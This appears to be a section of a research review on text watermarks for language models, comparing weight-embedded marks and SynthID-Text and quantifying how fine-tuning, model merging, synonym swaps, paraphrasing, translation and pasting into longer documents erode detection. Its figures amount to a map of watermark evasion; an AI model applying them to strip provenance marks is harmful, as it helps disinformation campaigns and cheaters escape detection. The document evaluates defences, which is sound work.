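OpenMark, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, trains the watermark and the model together, so that the mark consists of patterns the model can learn. It also penalises marks that a small change in the weights would erase. On Llama 3 8B, with 5% false positives, the detector caught 99% of marked texts before any changes to the model. It caught 70% after 300 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best older method in the same test. After the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked one, the detection rate was 57% for OpenMark and at most 34% for the other methods.

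OpenMark therefore slows the loss without stopping it. The researchers also checked whether the mark had merely changed into a form that the old detector couldn't read, but found that most of it had gone. At a 1% false positive rate, detection had fallen from 92% to 17% after the 1,500 steps, and refitting the detector to the altered model raised it only to 29%.

More training data made OpenMark last longer but also raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict. When Xue and colleagues increased the data from 64 million to 160 million tokens, the 1,500-step score at 5% false positives rose from 37% to 72%, and perplexity rose from 4.2 to 5.3. They call the perplexity increase moderate, though 5.3 is nearly 50% above the unmarked model's 3.6. Higher perplexity doesn't always mean worse writing, but a publisher would want to check the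 quality before releasing such a model.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with GaussMark's random changes, then trains the model further, rewarding it for text that scores highly on the GaussMark test while keeping that text close to good human writing. On 200-token texts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, MarkTune raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 78.8% to 96.4%.

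Detection then fell to 75.4% after 8-bit quantisation, 83.8% after pruning a fifth of the weights, and 58.4% after an even merge with the unmarked model. Even compression can weaken some built-in marks. MarkTune started out more detectable than GaussMark, faded no faster under LoRA fine-tuning on web text, and was still more detectable after 1,500 steps. Zhao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning of the finished model, which did the most damage in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues.

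OpenStamp, Bakshi and colleagues' method, changes only the last layer of the network, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. The changed layer favours similar groups of tokens in passages with similar meanings. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the detector caught nearly all marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, and quantisation made no real difference. LoRA fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened every mark in the comparison, but it weakened OpenStamp's the least.

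Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on instructions and answers, a common way to turn a basic language model into an assistant. OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B still scored 100% on news-style continuations, but only 70% on answers to instructions, and on Mistral-7B it scored 45% on answers. The distilled mark on Llama-2-7B scored 95% on news-style text but only 9% on answers. The scores on answers matter more for a model that people will mostly use as an assistant. A publisher can avoid part of this problem by adding the mark after its own instruction training, but it can't control what others do to the model later.

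### Could SynthID-Text go into the weights?

None of these marks is SynthID-Text, and none of the four studies reports a result for SynthID-Text built into a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base in the usual way, during sampling, and it detected 98.6% of marked texts at 1% false positives. Xue and colleagues distilled 12 sampling-time watermarks included in the OpenMarkX platform into weights, but did not report a score for SynthID-Text.

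SynthID-Text may be hard to build into a model through distillation, because the model has to learn the watermark's hidden rule from examples, and the rule gets harder to learn as it depends on more of the preceding text. Xue and colleagues found that when a Soft Red List mark depended on the previous two tokens, a marked text from the distilled model outscored an unmarked one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. SynthID-Text's seed depends on the previous four tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues left a distilled version of Gumbel sampling out of their tests because earlier work had found that it badly degraded the text. Neither result rules out a built-in SynthID-Text, but Google's evidence on detection and quality would not automatically apply to one.

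### How much a built-in mark would catch

A built-in mark can be useful even if some changes to the model remove it. Anyone who runs a marked model unchanged produces marked text, even without knowing about the watermark. SynthID-Text can't achieve that. Many home users run quantised models to save memory, and most of the marks in these studies survived quantisation well.

But a user who changes nothing may be running a model that someone else has changed. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that sharing edited versions is one of the main uses of open models, and point to almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face with more than 200 million downloads. Suppose half of a model's text came from untouched copies and half from copies altered as heavily as in their longest web-text test. A detector for the distilled mark would catch about 60% of that text, the average of 99% for the untouched copies and 22%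 for the altered ones. If the altered copies had only had LoRA training on mathematics, the detector would catch nearly all the general prose. The value of a built-in mark depends heavily on which versions people use, and Xue and colleagues accept that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited modification.

Built-in marks also come too late for models that are already public. OpenStamp requires the publisher to keep the original, unmarked weights secret, so Bakshi and colleagues say it isn't suitable for a model whose weights have already been released. Other methods face a similar practical problem, because people can keep using the old release. Newer marked models might gradually draw users away from it, but only if most leading publishers marked theirs, since anyone who wants unmarked text needs just one good unmarked model. Unmarked open models also limit the effect of marks on closed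 models. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that as open models approach the quality of closed ones, people give up less by avoiding a watermarked service.

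## What paraphrasing and editing do to the mark

People can edit watermarked text before anyone checks it for the mark. Each g-value depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token randomizes the scores of up to five tokens.

### How far one changed word reaches

Suppose an editor replaces each token independently with probability r. A token's score stays intact only if the editor keeps that token and the four before it, which happens with probability (1 − r)⁵. The average score's margin above 0.5 shrinks to that fraction of its former size, while the random noise in the average stays about the same. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length, so the detector needs 1/(1 − r)¹⁰ times as much text for the same confidence.

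The last column below applies this to the earlier single-layer example, where unedited marked text averages 0.655, with 200 tokens and 1% false positives.

| Tokens replaced | Scores intact | Text needed for the same confidence | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1× | 98% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9× | 60% |
| 20% | 33% | 9.3× | 19% |
| 50% | 3% | about 1,000× | 1% |

With half the tokens replaced, the detector flags marked text hardly more often than unmarked text.

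The calculation assumes that every token carries equally strong evidence, that each edit replaces one token with one other, and that edits fall independently. Real edits often cluster, which does less damage. Rewriting one block of 20 tokens in a 200-token text spoils at most 24 scores, while changing every tenth token spoils nearly 100. Cutting a sentence removes its evidence but spoils only four of the remaining scores, and moving a paragraph spoils four at each new join. Reordering a text therefore has little effect on the mark, as long as the wording within sentences stays the same.

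With a shorter window, edits would damage fewer scores. If each score depended only on a token and the one before it, 64% of scores would stay intact after 20% of tokens were replaced. But shorter windows recur more often, so repeated context masking would leave more tokens unmarked.

### Synonyms and small edits

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tested several kinds of edit on 200-token passages from Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model. They used 200 marked texts and 200 human-written ones. They were also promoting a rival scheme, SynGuard, which adds a second mark tied to meaning. For each kind of edit, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, so the false-positive rate differs between kinds of edit.

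| Edit | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms, 30% setting | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms, 50% setting | 91% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms, 70% setting | 82% | 3.5% |
| Mild paraphrase, new words only | 92% | 12.5% |
| Mild paraphrase, new words and new order | 89.5% | 23% |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |

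If the synonym test had really changed half the tokens, only 3% of the scores would have remained, and the detector could not have caught 91% of the texts. The test probably changed fewer. The program hid a word that had a synonym and used BERT, an older language model, to predict the likeliest word to fill the gap, which is often the original word. It also stopped early if it ran out of words to replace. The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on how much changed.

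Better statistical tests can recover some of the evidence that light edits remove. In a 2025 study of goodness-of-fit tests, He and colleagues deleted or replaced 10% or 20% of the words in marked text from three open models. They compared eight tests that use the whole distribution of token scores, whereas the usual detector uses only a total or average. They report that detection power stayed high across three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. An operator could adopt such a test without changing how it marks text.

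### Paraphrase, summary and translation

Full paraphrasing damages the mark far more. Chen and colleagues edited 250-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B and set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked texts. The last column shows their variant of SynthID-Text, which weakens each layer of the tournament.

| Edit | Standard SynthID-Text | Weaker-layer variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Random token replacement | 81.1% | 84.8% |
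| Translation by a GPT model into another language and back | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Rephrasing by a GPT model | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 8.7% | 10.3% |

Han and colleagues also used DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, but their detection rates of around 90% aren't directly comparable with the 8.7% here. They set its control for word changes to 5 and 10 on a scale that runs to 100, and they accepted at least 125 times as many false positives. Those two choices can make a watermark look sturdy or useless, so a detection rate after paraphrasing means little without them.

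The variant's advantage nearly disappears under rephrasing. ENS-MCMark, the newer scheme in the same study, reached at most 16.4%, so replacing SynthID-Text with another of these schemes would not solve the problem.

Paraphrasing didn't remove every trace of the watermark, however. The median text rewritten by DIPPER still scored higher than about 90% of unmarked texts would. That evidence is far too weak to support an accusation, but it should get stronger as texts get longer. If it grows at the usual rate, the detector would catch half of such texts at about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words.

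*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* reports a much smaller test on five texts that the researchers generated with Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-4o then paraphrased and summarised each one. The researchers counted a mean score of 0.52 or more as a detection.

| Version | Scores of the five texts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.520, 0.527, 0.521, 0.505, 0.526 | 4 of 5 |
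| Paraphrase | 0.489, 0.493, 0.518, 0.501, 0.509 | 0 of 5 |
| Summary | 0.515, 0.497, 0.513, 0.511, 0.487 | 0 of 5 |

The test shows that an ordinary request to a chatbot can push a marked text below the threshold. It can't establish how often that happens, because zero detections in five is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 45%. The originals were also close to the threshold, since the best scored only 0.527. A weighted or Bayesian detector might have given them a wider margin. The summaries probably lost evidence of the mark because they used new wording and had fewer tokens.

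Translating text into another language and back weakened the mark less than rephrasing did in Chen and colleagues' test, presumably because many of the original phrases returned. In Han and colleagues' test of SynGuard, detection after translation into Chinese and back was 68% with a small open translation model and 92% with Google Translate, at similar false-positive rates. They didn't report the same comparison for SynthID-Text. Text that stays in the other language has almost none of its original tokens, so it should lose nearly all of the mark.

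### Marked passages in longer documents

People also paste AI-written passages into their own writing. The marked words stay intact, but a detector that scores the whole document averages them with unmarked ones. If w of a document's n tokens carry the mark, the detector's confidence is proportional to w/√n. When a 4,000-token report contains a 400-token marked passage, scoring the whole report gives less than a third of the confidence that scoring the passage alone would give.

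In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) inserted 400-token marked answers into Wikipedia text. The answers came from Qwen 3.5-27B, a larger open model than those in the other tests. Whole-document detection stopped being significant at the 1% level once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. The detector for TextSeal, a rival watermark from Meta, searches for marked passages within a document. It still found the 400 tokens in a 12,000-token document when they were in a single block. In an 8,000-token document, it found the mark when the researchers split the tokens into three pieces, but did poorly with five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

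Checking many passages requires a stricter threshold for each one, as does trying many developers' detectors. Setting that threshold requires a known false-positive rate for each passage. SynthID-Text's weighted mean can provide one, so a similar search should in principle work with Google's watermark. Sander and colleagues argue that SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector can't, and found that it became much less accurate on kinds of text outside its training data. An operator who relies on the Bayesian detector would benefit from including edited text in the training set.

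When Han and colleagues pasted marked passages into human text ten times as long, their chosen threshold caught 99.5% of the marked documents but also flagged 53% of the unmarked ones. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that F1 was highest with a threshold that flagged most documents, so the 53% doesn't show how often a working detector would accuse human writers. An operator that held false positives at 1% would miss most of the marked documents.

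### Who would rewrite the text

Dathathri and colleagues accept that paraphrasing by a language model weakens the mark, but add that it "usually does change the text significantly". That deters people who want to keep the exact wording of, say, a poem or a carefully drafted speech. Many users also have no reason to rewrite the text, because they aren't hiding their use of AI.

If a student submits a 500-word essay from a watermarked chatbot without changing it, the essay has around 650 tokens, well above the 250 at which Chen and colleagues detected 93.8% of unedited texts. Even if the student changed one token in ten at random, the essay would hold about as much evidence of the watermark as 250 unedited tokens. The watermark therefore works well here if the teacher has access to the right detector.

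But the student could also ask a second chatbot to rephrase the essay. The request takes less than a minute, and the result would still answer the question. Students are probably more likely to do this if they expect a check. A detector that catches most cheating in its first term could catch much less once students learn how it works. None of these experiments measures how students would adapt, because programs made all the edits.

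The result also depends on which chatbot does the paraphrasing. In the small Gemma test, the detector found no mark in GPT-4o's paraphrases, but Claude now marks the words it chooses. A student who has Claude rephrase a Gemini essay may remove Google's mark and add Anthropic's. If more chatbots marked their text, paraphrasing would be a less reliable way to hide AI use, although people could still paraphrase with unmarked open-weight models.

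The argument that people won't bother to rewrite marked text has little force for organised disinformation campaigns, whose operators have more reason and more capacity to do it. They care more about the message than the exact words, and they may want many versions of each post anyway, since identical posts are easy to spot. They can automate the rewriting or use an unmarked model from the start.

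A careless campaign might still leave evidence across many posts. If the median result for DIPPER held throughout, ten rewritten texts of 250 tokens each, equivalent to about 36 short social media posts, would together score about 4.1 standard deviations above chance. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 50,000 tries. An investigator would need to know which posts belonged together, and the campaign would need to have used one marked model throughout.

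### Combining the mark with other evidence

Dathathri and colleagues say that no method of detecting AI text is foolproof and that several can work together. The watermark accounts for most detections when a student pastes an essay unchanged, but a post hoc classifier accounts for most detections of rewritten text. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of rephrased essays with 1% false positives, and the watermark catches 12.7% with 0.1%. If their errors are independent, flagging an essay when either method does would catch about 65%, with 1.1% false positives. Nearly all of both would come from the classifier, so the combined method would share its weaknesses.

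Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, while a post hoc detector did poorly on languages outside its training. A campaign that rewrites its posts in a less common language could therefore weaken both methods, since the rewriting would damage the watermark and the detector may not have been trained on that language.

If a provider stores the text its model generates, searching those records for passages with the same meaning might find a paraphrase that the watermark detector misses. The loss of privacy is hard to justify for checking a student's homework. A serious disinformation investigation is a stronger reason to search, but the search can help only if the campaign used a provider that kept records.

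A positive result needs support from other evidence, because a forged mark could cause a text to be attributed to a model that didn't write it. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the text may be human-written, come from an unmarked model, or have been paraphrased.
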